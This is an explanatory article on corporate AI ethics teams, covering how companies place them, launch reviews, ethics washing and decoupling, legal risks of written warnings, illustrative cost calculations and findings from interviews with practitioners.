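# Corporate AI ethics teams and their effect on company risk, internal conflict and reputation

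## What corporate AI ethics teams do and what is disputed about them

A corporate AI ethics team is responsible for identifying and reducing harm from the AI that its company builds or uses. These teams have names such as responsible AI, responsible innovation or AI responsibility, and usually include engineers, product managers and researchers. Technology companies took up the work in earnest around 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of the people who do it. In the early years, the work depended heavily on individual enthusiasts. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs and routine procedures.

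Meta, Twitter and Microsoft each closed an AI ethics team between September 2022 and March 2023, and Amazon did the same at its streaming service Twitch (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). European privacy law requires certain organisations to appoint a data protection officer, but the EU's AI Act does not require any dedicated team or role (*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Companies can therefore decide for themselves whether such a team lowers their legal, financial and reputational risk or mainly causes internal conflict and public embarrassment.

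The question came up again in August 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into the division that handles lobbying. The same month OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist turned out to have left, and the company had named no replacement, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*

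### The work itself

The task that bears most directly on company risk is the launch review, a compulsory or optional check on a product before release. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who do AI ethics work at eight technology companies. In the well-developed review they describe, legal and policy staff flag products that look risky. The product team then provides a risk assessment, test results and comparisons with standard benchmarks. Ethics staff and senior leaders read these and decide on fixes. Essential fixes must go in before release, while slower ones wait for a later version. One interviewee described the review as another step in a process that already included privacy, accessibility and security. It was optional at first, and staff had to go round "banging on virtual doors" until leadership made it a requirement.

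Testing for bias means measuring whether a system works worse for some groups than for others. Companies often hold no data on their users' race or sex, so some interviewees split users by language, region or zip code instead. Some teams built their fairness measures into the A/B testing platform, which engineers use to compare two versions of a product. Engineers then see the fairness figures next to the commercial ones without having to ask for them.

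Much of the teams' other work is routine. Ethics staff compile inventories of the AI models a company runs, listing the data behind each model and the person responsible for it. Sometimes they discover that a model's original developers have left and nobody fully understands it. They also write policies, advise product teams on request, and run workshops on other companies' well-known failures. Some publish research, and Twitter's team rushed to release months of its work in the weeks before Elon Musk took over. During elections or after a burst of bad press, ethics staff also make emergency fixes, often with more freedom to act than usual.

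### Where companies put the teams

Large companies often organize AI ethics work in several ways at once. Until early 2023, Microsoft had a central team that studied possible harms and answered questions from product teams across the company. It also had an Office of Responsible AI, which still sets company-wide policy.

A company can place ethics specialists inside its product groups instead of in a central team. Microsoft and Meta both defended their cuts by telling Bove that they were bringing the work closer to engineering and design. This argument has some merit, since embedded staff hear about plans earlier. OpenAI's spokesperson went further in 2026, saying that ethics there has no single owner, according to Female Invest's *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, a copy of a Financial Times report. In *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, an essay for the Tencent Research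 Institute on why Silicon Valley keeps losing its ethicists, 波波夫 (2026) objects that spreading the responsibility dissolves the dedicated oversight.

Other companies treat the work as compliance. Google's Responsible Innovation team sat inside the Office of Compliance and Integrity and checked internal projects against the company's published AI principles, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google also had responsible-AI groups in its research division. In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving them to DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The usual problem with a research group is its distance from products. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found much academic work on fairness unusable, partly because it assumes demographic data their companies did not have.

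Some firms appoint one senior ethics officer instead of an ethics team. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) warned against making ethics a separate mandate for one officer when it should belong to the whole organisation. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) favoured appointing such an officer but noted that these officers often lack the technical and operational expertise to put a strategy into practice.

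Companies can also use boards or committees. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) reports that Adobe and Sony have internal ones, and describes a committee reading a project proposal and sending back guidance. An outside advisory board is not an AI ethics team as defined here, because its members do not work for the company, but companies sometimes use one for the same purpose. Some companies add outside advisers or people from civil society to a committee of their own staff, according to the *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025).

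The work of ethics teams can overlap with that of neighbouring departments. At a company that develops AI models, a safety team studies severe risks from those models, such as help with building weapons. That is in principle a separate job from checking whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, but the 90 people at Google did both kinds of work. They tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Evidence about safety teams is therefore relevant here where those teams reviewed releases or advised on them.

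A legal department's client is the company, and it asks what the law permits, whereas an ethics team is supposed to ask who might get hurt. Lawyers also have far more power. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees advised using them as the arbitrator, because a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of executives who object. Content moderators judge whether users' posts follow a platform's rules. Many companies put moderation under "trust and safety", and some put AI ethics work there too, but most moderators have no say in model design.

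### The positions

Defenders of the teams argue that a fault a colleague finds before launch takes some engineering work to fix, whereas one the public finds may lead to a lawsuit or a month of bad headlines. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in many studies make this case to their own leadership when seeking a budget, promising lasting customer trust and fewer legal problems. Their argument calls for some caution because their jobs depend on it. But there is some evidence that employees do find such faults before launch. Interviewees who had worked on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, told Ahlawat and colleagues that people inside the company already knew about certain faults that dominated the news after a release.

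Critics argue that corporate AI ethics teams lack the power to change much. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that draws on 25 interviews, describes individuals pushing for ethics without institutional support while repeated reorganisations break up the working relationships they rely on. Over 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention companies putting ethics work behind other AI development.

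A second complaint is that the teams get in the way. Seven of Ahlawat and colleagues' 26 interviewees described turf wars with product teams, some of whose members resented outsiders telling them what was right for their own platform. A team can also give the press a standard by which to condemn the company. In early 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that developing AI responsibly was the top priority for the year. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* opened with that promise, then reported that the team reviewing projects against Google's principles had lost its leader and faced a restructuring. The story would have been less newsworthy about a company with no such promise or team. Critics outside industry call the teams ethics washing, meaning that they advertise a commitment that has little effect on decisions.

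These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a team without power cannot delay a launch for long. A powerless team can still annoy its colleagues and raise the public's expectations, so the worst arrangement for a company might be a prominent team that nobody has to listen to.

A third view is that a team's effect depends on its mandate, meaning whether it can formally advise, require a review, delay a launch or stop it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) make a similar argument about boards in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Their main design questions include whether a board's decisions bind the company and what its responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources should be. They hold that each choice affects how far the board can reduce risk. The chain of managers a team reports to probably matters as well. It worried the Google staff in 2026, who feared for their independence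 and their access to the developers of Google's Gemini models, while the company said the move would strengthen their influence on safety.

The third view is attractive but a little too easy to defend, because its supporters can attribute any failure to a weak mandate and any success to a strong one. For the view to be worth anything, they have to specify in advance which powers matter and then show that teams with those powers do better than teams without them.

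### Four outcomes that come apart

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. People who say a team "works" may mean that it reduced harm to the public, saved the company money, prevented internal conflict, or improved the company's reputation. One of these often improves without the others.

Reducing harm to the public can conflict with reducing costs to the company. Ahlawat and colleagues describe executives at a social media company who wanted to cut back all political and civic content to entertain users better. An integrity team objected that some of that content had real social value. In another case, blocking or altering a system's answers whenever certain identity terms appeared gave the company less to worry about, but also erased the people those terms describe. A team that only protected the company would have approved of both measures. Conversely, delaying a launch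 may spare the public some harm but cost the company considerable revenue. Any calculation of cost has to include that delay and the team's salaries, as well as the fines and settlements avoided.

Internal conflict is hard to interpret. At one company, the ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product, but the product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point. After some negotiation, the feature stayed, and the product team accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. The dispute was a turf war, but it also made the product safer. A company with no such disputes may have an excellent process or an ethics team that has stopped asking for changes.

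Of the four, reputation is perhaps the least closely tied to what a company's products do to users. It can improve after an announcement that changes no product and suffer when the company dismisses an employee, even if no user is harmed.

### The incident that did not happen

An AI incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm. When an ethics team prevents one before release, the public sees nothing. Ahlawat and colleagues observe that even inside the company, it is difficult to evaluate the harm averted when a product changes on the team's advice, so keeping the team funded is a constant struggle.

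A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to tell whether an ethics team has prevented scandals. Suppose a team changes ten products in a year, each of which would otherwise have had an independent 5% chance of causing a scandal, and every change works perfectly. On average, the team has prevented half a scandal. But without the team, there would still have been about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of no scandal from those products, so the finance director can't tell from a clean record whether the team made a difference. The team would have to change 59 such products, with no scandal from any of them, before the chance of the same record without its changes fell below 5%.

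Failures are much better documented than successes. A dismissal has a date, a name and often a former employee willing to talk, and Bove's list of closures could draw on several earlier news reports. The public mostly learns of successes through interviews like those conducted by Ahlawat and colleagues, who had to omit which company each participant worked for, to protect them. Outsiders therefore cannot check an account of a repaired product against the product itself. Companies have little reason to publicize a prevented harm, because doing so means admitting how close their product came to causing it.

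Counting incidents does not solve this problem. Deng and colleagues note that ethics staff increasingly log the failures that users report. A company that hires a team may well record more problems the following year simply because someone is now logging them. Selection bias can also distort comparisons between firms. If firms with large and risky AI products are the most likely to set up ethics teams, they will have more incidents than firms without teams, however good the teams are.

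Controlled experiments would help, but Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 studies they reviewed, compared with 106 that used interviews. They included only research that engaged practitioners directly, so their review excludes statistical comparisons between companies.

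## Why a team might lower risk, do nothing or raise costs

An ethics team prevents an AI incident only if its staff see the product before release and detect the problem, and the product's managers follow their advice. The team may hear about a launch too late, or lack the data to notice that a system works badly for some users. A manager with a deadline can also launch despite a correct warning.

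A team that is middling at every step achieves very little, because the chances of success at each step multiply. In an example with invented numbers, a company launches 40 AI products a year, each with a 5% chance of causing an incident that costs $10 million. Its expected loss, the average over many such years, is 40 × 0.05 × $10 million = $20 million a year. Its ethics team, which costs $4 million a year, sees half the launches, detects 40% of the problems in them, and gets the company to act on half of those it detects. The team therefore prevents 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of the expected loss, or $2 million a year, which is half of what it costs.

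Suppose the company then makes the review compulsory for every launch, and managers follow 90% of the advice. The same staff, still detecting 40% of problems, now prevent 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the loss, or $7.2 million. Hiring better experts instead would have saved much less. If the original team had detected 80% of problems, with nothing else changed, it would have saved $4 million, just enough to cover its cost.

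The company might not have to review every launch, though. If half the launches carried 80% of the expected loss, and the team could tell which ones, reviewing only those would save $5.76 million.

### Teams that change nothing

A company may pay for an ethics team and then ignore it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered an explanation. They argued that organisations set up many of their offices and programmes because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. But the expected structure often gets in the way of the work, so organisations let their actual work diverge from it, which is called decoupling.

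Meyer and Rowan describe how an organisation maintains such a gap. Managers delegate to professionals and don't inspect the results. They keep goals vague and focus on activity rather than outcomes. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. An AI ethics team could do the same by reporting how many reviews it completed and how many engineers it trained. Nobody has to lie, because people assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and staff may work hard informally to make things function. As a result, the organisation has fewer internal disputes and gains support from a wider range of outsiders.

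An ethics team that is decoupled from product decisions may still benefit the company. Meyer and Rowan write that using accepted procedures "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". Such a team could therefore, in principle, slightly reduce legal risk without making the products any less harmful.

The theory fits schools and hospitals better than it fits businesses, whose customers can often judge what they buy. Meyer and Rowan point out, for example, that customers and governments can inspect each car. AI products may fall somewhere in between, because a job applicant can't tell from one rejection whether a hiring tool is biased. The theory also implies that organizations will keep structures that society firmly expects them to have. The closures of ethics teams in 2022 and 2023 suggest that customers and investors did not yet expect every respectable technology company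 to have one.

Decoupling concerns the gap between a company's structure and its daily work, while ethics washing concerns what the company tells the public. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to law. His example is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, for which she blamed the British government. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) makes the complaint more generally, saying that ethics becomes a "reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

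Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical approach seriously:

- regular involvement of the people affected
- independent outside oversight
- openness about why the company took each decision
- a stable and justified list of standards
- no use of ethics as a substitute for human rights
- a clear statement of what happens when ethical commitments and the law conflict

These would expose a good deal of empty talk. But none of them requires that anyone be able to stop a launch.

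Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that some critics reduce ethics to corporate boards and public relations, and so dismiss moral reasoning that could help people judge technology policy. Similarly, even if a company uses its ethics team for publicity, the team's analysis may still be sound and may have improved a product.

A company may also set up a team in good faith and weaken it later. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition weakens ethics teams even where nobody is hostile to ethics. Shorter development cycles leave less time for review. Responsibility spreads across legal, policy, security and product staff until it is unclear who can object, and the ethics team ends up only advising. Frimpong worked from public documents and statements, which can show that a team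 lost formal authority but are a poor guide to how often managers ignored it. If the account is right, competition reduces both the share of launches a team sees and the share of its advice that managers follow, so the two losses multiply.

### How outsiders might recognise a symbolic office

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) tried to work out how an outsider could tell whether a company's ethics office matters. They define an AI ethics office as a unit that works with other units, including research and development, to bring the company's AI into line with ethical values. The office is merely symbolic if it advertises that it promotes such values but doesn't do so. By this definition, even a well-intentioned office that writes thoughtful recommendations is symbolic if the rest of the company carries on as before.

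Biddle and colleagues hold that an ethics office avoids being merely symbolic if and only if it has organisational power. They take their account of power from strategic contingency theory, which Hickson and four colleagues published in 1971. On this theory, a department has power to the extent that other departments depend on what it does. It must meet three conditions, each of them at least to some degree:

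- **Coping with uncertainty.** The department manages something unpredictable that matters to the whole organisation. For an ethics office, this might be how users, regulators and affected communities will respond to a product.
- **Being hard to replace.** Its staff have expertise that the company can't easily get elsewhere. Ethics staff would need to understand both ethics and AI, and get on with engineers.
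- **Centrality.** Its work connects with that of many other departments, and the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

Their example of an office without power is the outside council that Google announced in March 2019 to advise on its AI principles. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that Google's developers could ignore. Google dissolved it after nine days because of objections to its membership.

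Biddle and colleagues think a company might come to depend on its ethics office if customers or the public demanded ethical products, if governments required them, or if powerful people such as investors and hard-to-replace employees threatened to leave. They think all three conditions are difficult to sustain in a private firm. The public rarely knows enough about what AI companies do, politicians may rely on technology firms for campaign money, and executives have their own financial interests.

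Biddle and colleagues offer investigators a list of questions rather than a score. The most telling ones are about behaviour: whether some projects need the ethics office's approval, whether it has ever refused one, and whether other departments comply with its requests. Others concern its budget, the number of full-time staff compared with the number of developers, who can dismiss them, and whether former employees may criticise the company freely. A company that advertises its ethics office takes on an obligation to answer such questions in good faith. Biddle and colleagues count a refusal as a reason to suspect ethics washing, though other evidence could outweigh it. They leave open what to conclude when a company that never advertised any commitment stays silent.

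Biddle and colleagues also answer the objection that their standard is too demanding. A powerless office might put up posters about social responsibility that prompt a researcher to think about a harm they would otherwise have missed. Biddle and colleagues accept this but still call such an office performative. Power also doesn't guarantee that a company does what it advertises. The office may be too small for the company, or the company may skip the ethics review whenever a deadline is close. In the worst case, people engaged in misconduct take control of the office and use its power to hide it.

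The account is useful, but its centrality condition suits preventive teams badly. Closing a team that often holds up launches will speed up the company's main work, at least until something goes wrong. In a footnote, Biddle and colleagues cite technology companies that closed their ethics offices without apparent disruption as evidence that the offices were not central. But a company may not notice the loss of a safeguard until it needs one. The condition works much better where the law makes an ethics check a condition of sale, since the company then can't launch without the people who do it. Elsewhere, a record of products changed or refused is probably the better sign, though it can also mislead, because product teams that expect a refusal may fix the problem before they ask.

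### Delay, disputes and written warnings

A team can also leave the company worse off than if it had none, most obviously through delay. Every review takes time, and the team will hold up some products that would never have caused an incident.

Public disputes are less frequent but can cost more. Experts hired to judge the harm a company's products might do will know when managers ignore their judgement. If the issue is serious, some may resign or talk to reporters, who will take their word more seriously than an outside critic's.

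Return to the imaginary company and add a 3% yearly chance of a dispute that costs $20 million. That adds $0.6 million to the team's expected annual cost, which rises to $4.6 million. The team pays for itself when

share of launches seen × share of problems detected × share of advice followed × $20 million > $4.6 million,

so the three shares multiplied together must exceed 0.23. With detection at 40%, the first and last shares multiplied together must exceed 0.575. A team that sees only half the launches can't reach this even if managers always obey it. A team that sees every launch reaches it once managers follow more than 57.5% of its advice. At 90%, the company comes out $2.6 million ahead. Delays could easily use that up: if the team held back ten launches a year, an average cost of $260,000 per delay would be enough.

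An ethics team's documents can also become evidence against the company. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and a memo from the team may show that the company knew of a danger and went ahead. Plaintiffs suing Meta have used its internal research in this way. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, discusses the same problem for red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Good testing produces extensive records, they write, so the fear of litigation discourages companies from documenting it.

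Experiments give some support to this fear. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the carmaker had weighed the risk against the cost of a safety improvement. Carmakers that had done such an analysis faced punitive damages, which exist to punish rather than to compensate, more often than those that had not. Doing the analysis well did not protect them. When the company had put a higher value on a human life, participants used that number as a starting point and set a higher penalty. In later experiments that Viscusi describes in *Punitive Damages*, the size of the award also depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial.

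These were answers to a survey, and an ethics team's memo is rather different from a cost-benefit analysis. In his reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun was not surprised by the result, given the outrage when people learned that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an eleven-dollar safety change to its Pinto. Jurors seem to resent a company that puts a price on lives and decides against the repair. A memo that recommends a repair might not offend them in the same way, unless managers rejected the recommendation.

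Even a cautious decision can later be used against a company in court. Two Google engineers left the company in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot they had developed. They founded Character.AI, and Google rehired both in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Fortune (2026) reports that lawyers for families whose children had died or suffered psychological harm cited the refusal in arguing that Google was responsible. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on the plaintiffs' side, said that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged Google's "actual knowledge" of the harms. Brittain (2025) reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* that the judge declined to rule out Google's liability for aiding Character.AI. The companies settled in January 2026, so no court decided how much the refusal should count. Google would probably have looked better if it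 had kept its distance from the founders afterwards.

A warning also gives managers the chance to act in time. Suppose a warning on file doubles the cost of an incident from $10 million to $20 million. The imaginary company would have two incidents a year without its team. In the version where the team sees half the launches, it flags 0.4 of these incidents on average, and managers act on half the flags. That prevents 0.2 incidents and saves $2 million. The other 0.2 still happen, and the warnings on file add $2 million to their cost, which cancels the saving. In the version with compulsory review and 90% compliance, the warnings save $7.2 million and add only $0.8 million in costs.

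If having a warning on file raises the cost of an incident by a fraction *k*, warnings save money when managers act on more than *k*/(1 + *k*) of them. If it doubles the cost, *k* is 1 and managers must act on more than half. A company that intends to ignore most warnings therefore has a financial reason to avoid putting them in writing.

Not writing things down is dangerous too. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that punishing verdicts led American carmakers to give up systematic safety analysis, and cites General Motors as an example. The company told its staff to avoid the word "defect", and officials at safety meetings would nod at a proposed action that everyone knew would never happen. A faulty ignition switch caused thirteen documented deaths. GM paid a $35 million fine in 2014 for failing to report the fault, and recalled 29 million vehicles for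 this and other defects. Viscusi can't show that the earlier verdicts caused this silence, only that it was a likely response to them. Still, the case is a strong argument against treating ignorance as a defence. He proposes giving safety analyses legal protection.

Lawyers can already offer partial protection. According to Eichen and colleagues, test results are probably confidential if a lawyer directed the tests in order to give legal advice, though no court had directly ruled on this for AI red teaming. Employees can still be questioned about the underlying facts, even if they learned them only from a protected report. Companies must also restrict the results to people who need them, which makes it harder for an ethics team to warn everyone who could fix the problem and so may reduce the share of advice that managers follow. Eichen and colleagues also say the safest course is to disclose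 nothing about the tests to the public or regulators. A company may therefore be silent on legal advice, so its silence is weaker evidence of ethics washing than Biddle and colleagues suppose.

Two simplifications in this arithmetic make the weaker team look better than it is. It assumes that the team's chance of getting its way is the same for every product, but managers are probably least willing to delay the launches that matter most. It also keeps the chance of a public dispute at 3%, although staff who are overruled half the time have more to complain about than staff who are overruled one time in ten.

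Other omissions make teams look less useful than they may be. Many products can share one underlying AI model, so a single repair might prevent several incidents. Engineers may take more care when they know a review is coming. An average of $10 million doesn't show how much a team might save by preventing a rare disaster that costs $1 billion. The calculation also counts only what the company pays, so it leaves out harm to users who never sue.

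### Estimating the return on investment

*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) offers companies a more elaborate way to calculate this. Three of its five authors were at IBM. Its framework covers three kinds of return on any spending on AI ethics, including spending on a team. Economic returns include new customers and avoided fines. Reputational returns include trust, loyalty and easier recruitment. The third kind is capabilities, such as skills or software that the company can later use for something else. The company reduces the returns that arrive in later years, adds up all the returns, subtracts the investment and divides the result by the investment.

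Bevilacqua and colleagues give the example of a company with $100 million in revenue that spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risks. The EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would have allowed fines of up to 6% of revenue, or $6 million. They assume that the platform avoids this fine in the second year, and they discount the saving by 10%, to $5.4 million, because of the delay. Subtracting the $1 million cost leaves $4.4 million, a return of 440%.

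This calculation assumes that the company would certainly receive the maximum fine without the platform, and that the platform would rule it out. The $1 million platform would break even only if it cut the chance of the $5.4 million fine by about 18.5 percentage points. If the chance was 5% and the platform halved it, the expected saving would be $135,000, and the company would lose more than 86% of its investment.

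The reputational return has even less support. Bevilacqua and colleagues assume that good press in the second year is worth $0.5 million to the company, or $0.45 million after the reduction, which raises the total return to 485%. In the example, they don't explain why the press would be good or what it would lead anyone to buy. They cite an IBM finding that nearly 70% of employees would be more likely to accept a job at a company they consider environmentally and socially responsible. That is what people say about responsible employers in general, and it doesn't show that an AI ethics programme would attract them. The calculation also leaves out bad press, so it can't represent a company whose ethics staff resign in public. And if a good reputation brings in customers, the calculation could count their spending twice, as reputation and as revenue.

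In the last step, the company spends another $0.3 million to use the platform for software testing as well, which saves $0.45 million after the reduction. This leaves the company $0.15 million better off but lowers the overall return to 385%, so a manager who judged the project by its percentage return would turn down a profitable addition.

Bevilacqua and colleagues call their example oversimplified and acknowledge that the framework is "not backed by data". It is a reasonable checklist of where returns might come from, but a finance director applying it to an ethics team would first have to estimate how much the team reduces the chance of a fine. That depends on which launches its staff see, what they notice and whether anyone listens to them.

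## What interviews with practitioners show about authority and staffing

Companies rarely publish how many launches their ethics staff see or how often managers follow the staff's advice. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from researchers who interviewed ethics staff.

To collect this research, Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Of the 161 papers that qualified, two date from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Interview studies far outnumber controlled experiments and had an average of 27 participants. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work.

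Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published papers that met the review's criteria, so they had some reason to favor both the industry and the method. They still reported that nearly every paper they reviewed mentions weak company support, and that most mention the low priority of ethics work. The papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them may rest on interviews with the same few teams. The field is small, and researchers often find new participants through earlier ones.

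Interviews can explain how an ethics team got into a meeting or why a manager ignored it, but they are a poor measure of how often either happened. Most interviewees do ethics work themselves and have reason to describe it as valuable and underfunded. The product managers who overrule them are seldom interviewed. None of the main studies measured what a company lost or saved, so they can show what limits a team's influence but not how much those limits cost the company.

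### From volunteers to job titles

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and eleven volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

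Rakova and colleagues compared the usual way of working with practices that were just starting to appear and with what the interviewees hoped for.

| | Usual in 2019 | Starting to appear | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before release, through reviews | Early enough to foresee the risks |
| How does it measure success? | Revenue, clicks and other product figures | Company-wide measures for ethics projects | Effects on society count in product targets and staff appraisals |
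| Who is responsible? | Nobody clearly | Several teams, using existing structures | Every product team, with a required review before release |
| How does it settle conflicts? | Individuals rely on their own values and contacts | Formal processes, with incentives too rigid to help | Leaders set priorities that follow from the company's mission |

In the conflicts row, the new practice was not clearly better than the old one. Some organisations had replaced individual judgement with formal processes but still rewarded engineers for complex technical solutions, whether or not anyone needed them. Staff who identified an ethical problem therefore had little reason to deal with it.

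Several other practices that were new in 2019 have since become much more common. In the early papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many staff had never tested a system for bias. Those who had often did so after a public incident, and some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Since 2023, researchers have found routine procedures such as in-house testing, mandatory checklists, internal audits and formal company policies, and specialist jobs ranging from software engineer to policy analyst. Documenting how a model behaves now counts towards some employees' performance targets.

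Most of this comparison is between different groups of people, interviewed a few years apart and possibly at different companies. Vaast made a better comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had come to see AI ethics as more important, which is encouraging but is little evidence of anyone's power to change a product.

The timing is also puzzling, since Meta, Twitter and Microsoft were closing ethics teams while this improvement was supposedly under way. Companies may have kept the routine checks and dropped the teams that devised them. Later researchers may also have interviewed mostly people who had kept their jobs.

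In finance, recruitment and healthcare, companies often required fairness testing but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people who knew how to do it, which is a clear case of decoupling. More than 120 of the papers reviewed report a lack of expertise even among people whose job includes this work. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A team working this way would detect few problems, however many launches it reviewed.

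The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, which now matters most. The latest paper is from August 2025, and most of the papers are about older predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues call for studies inside the leading AI developers, where they think the pressures may be different.

### Launch dates

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues examined what happens when ethics staff ask for changes. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others refused, citing non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers. The brief from Stanford's HAI draws on the same interviews, so it is not separate evidence.

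Most interviewees found their colleagues on product teams friendly, but problems arose when ethics advice threatened a launch date. Leaders set these dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided whether there was time for an ethics check. Many product teams consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when the only options were to rush or do nothing. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch.

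Unusually, Ali and colleagues also interviewed four people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics. One, a director at a large technology company, said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

One complacent director is weak evidence, but the researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six acquaintances are too few to generalize from, but the result is worrying because it means a team can miss a large share of launches even if nobody decided to exclude it.

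### Having a procedure and changing a product

Ahlawat and colleagues asked whether ethics staff manage to establish procedures and, separately, whether those procedures change products. They held 26 interviews between February and July 2023, half with people at social media companies and half at firms that sell to other businesses.

Teams had set up reviews, documentation and shared tools, and some interviewees said senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a product team had cherry-picked its data. But people who had talked at length about measuring problems often admitted they did not know much about how product teams reached their final decisions.

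This difference exists because measuring a problem takes a product team little effort, while fixing it may delay the product or remove something customers like. After one ethics team got a fairness measure into its company's testing platform, an engineer said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Managers at one company brought in an applied scientist's team three months before a high-priority launch. The scientist summarised their message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had clear ethics guidelines and an established release procedure, so an outsider who checked only whether it had a review process would have missed the problem.

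Product teams can also obstruct a review without refusing it. The same scientist's team could not access a version of a product that behaved like the one users would see, so it had to write its own programs to collect the product's outputs. Another interviewee said product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. In both cases the ethics staff had a formal role but learned less than they needed to, or learned it too late.

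Not all interviewees wanted more power. Many saw their job as giving product teams accurate information, and thought they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs themselves. Even the applied scientist, who was frustrated by compromises made for speed, thought product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This view is reasonable, since somebody has to weigh the whole product, and ethics staff who could overrule product managers on everything would need expertise well beyond ethics.

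Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a way to find out how much influence a team has. If a company's testing platform already measures bias, the company can record how often an update is approved despite exceeding the acceptable level. That would come close to measuring the share of the team's advice that managers follow, and would be far better evidence than what people recall in interviews.

### Metrics, reorganisations and personal risk

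Technology companies usually give each team numerical targets, often based on one main figure such as revenue or monthly users. Ali and colleagues found that these targets made ethics staff's work harder. Employees expected their managers to judge them on the targets, so working on an ethics problem took time away from work that would help them get promoted. Some product teams assumed that any improvement in fairness would make their model less accurate. One interviewee who often heard this objection said he had not seen it happen in practice.

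A doctoral student described an internship at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Almost nobody can do that calculation, and without it the company's default was to keep increasing engagement.

When ethics staff did offer numbers, engineers asked what score counted as a pass, such as whether a model had to reach 80% or 85% on a fairness measure. The question was reasonable, but often neither the law nor the research set a threshold, so the ethics staff seemed vague.

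Reorganisations made matters worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Staff without formal authority depend on personal contacts. Before presenting his results, one interviewee would work out who on a product team had the most influence and make sure that person attended. A reorganisation can undo months of such work. Presumably it does less damage where every product has to pass a review, because access to product teams then depends less on whom staff know.

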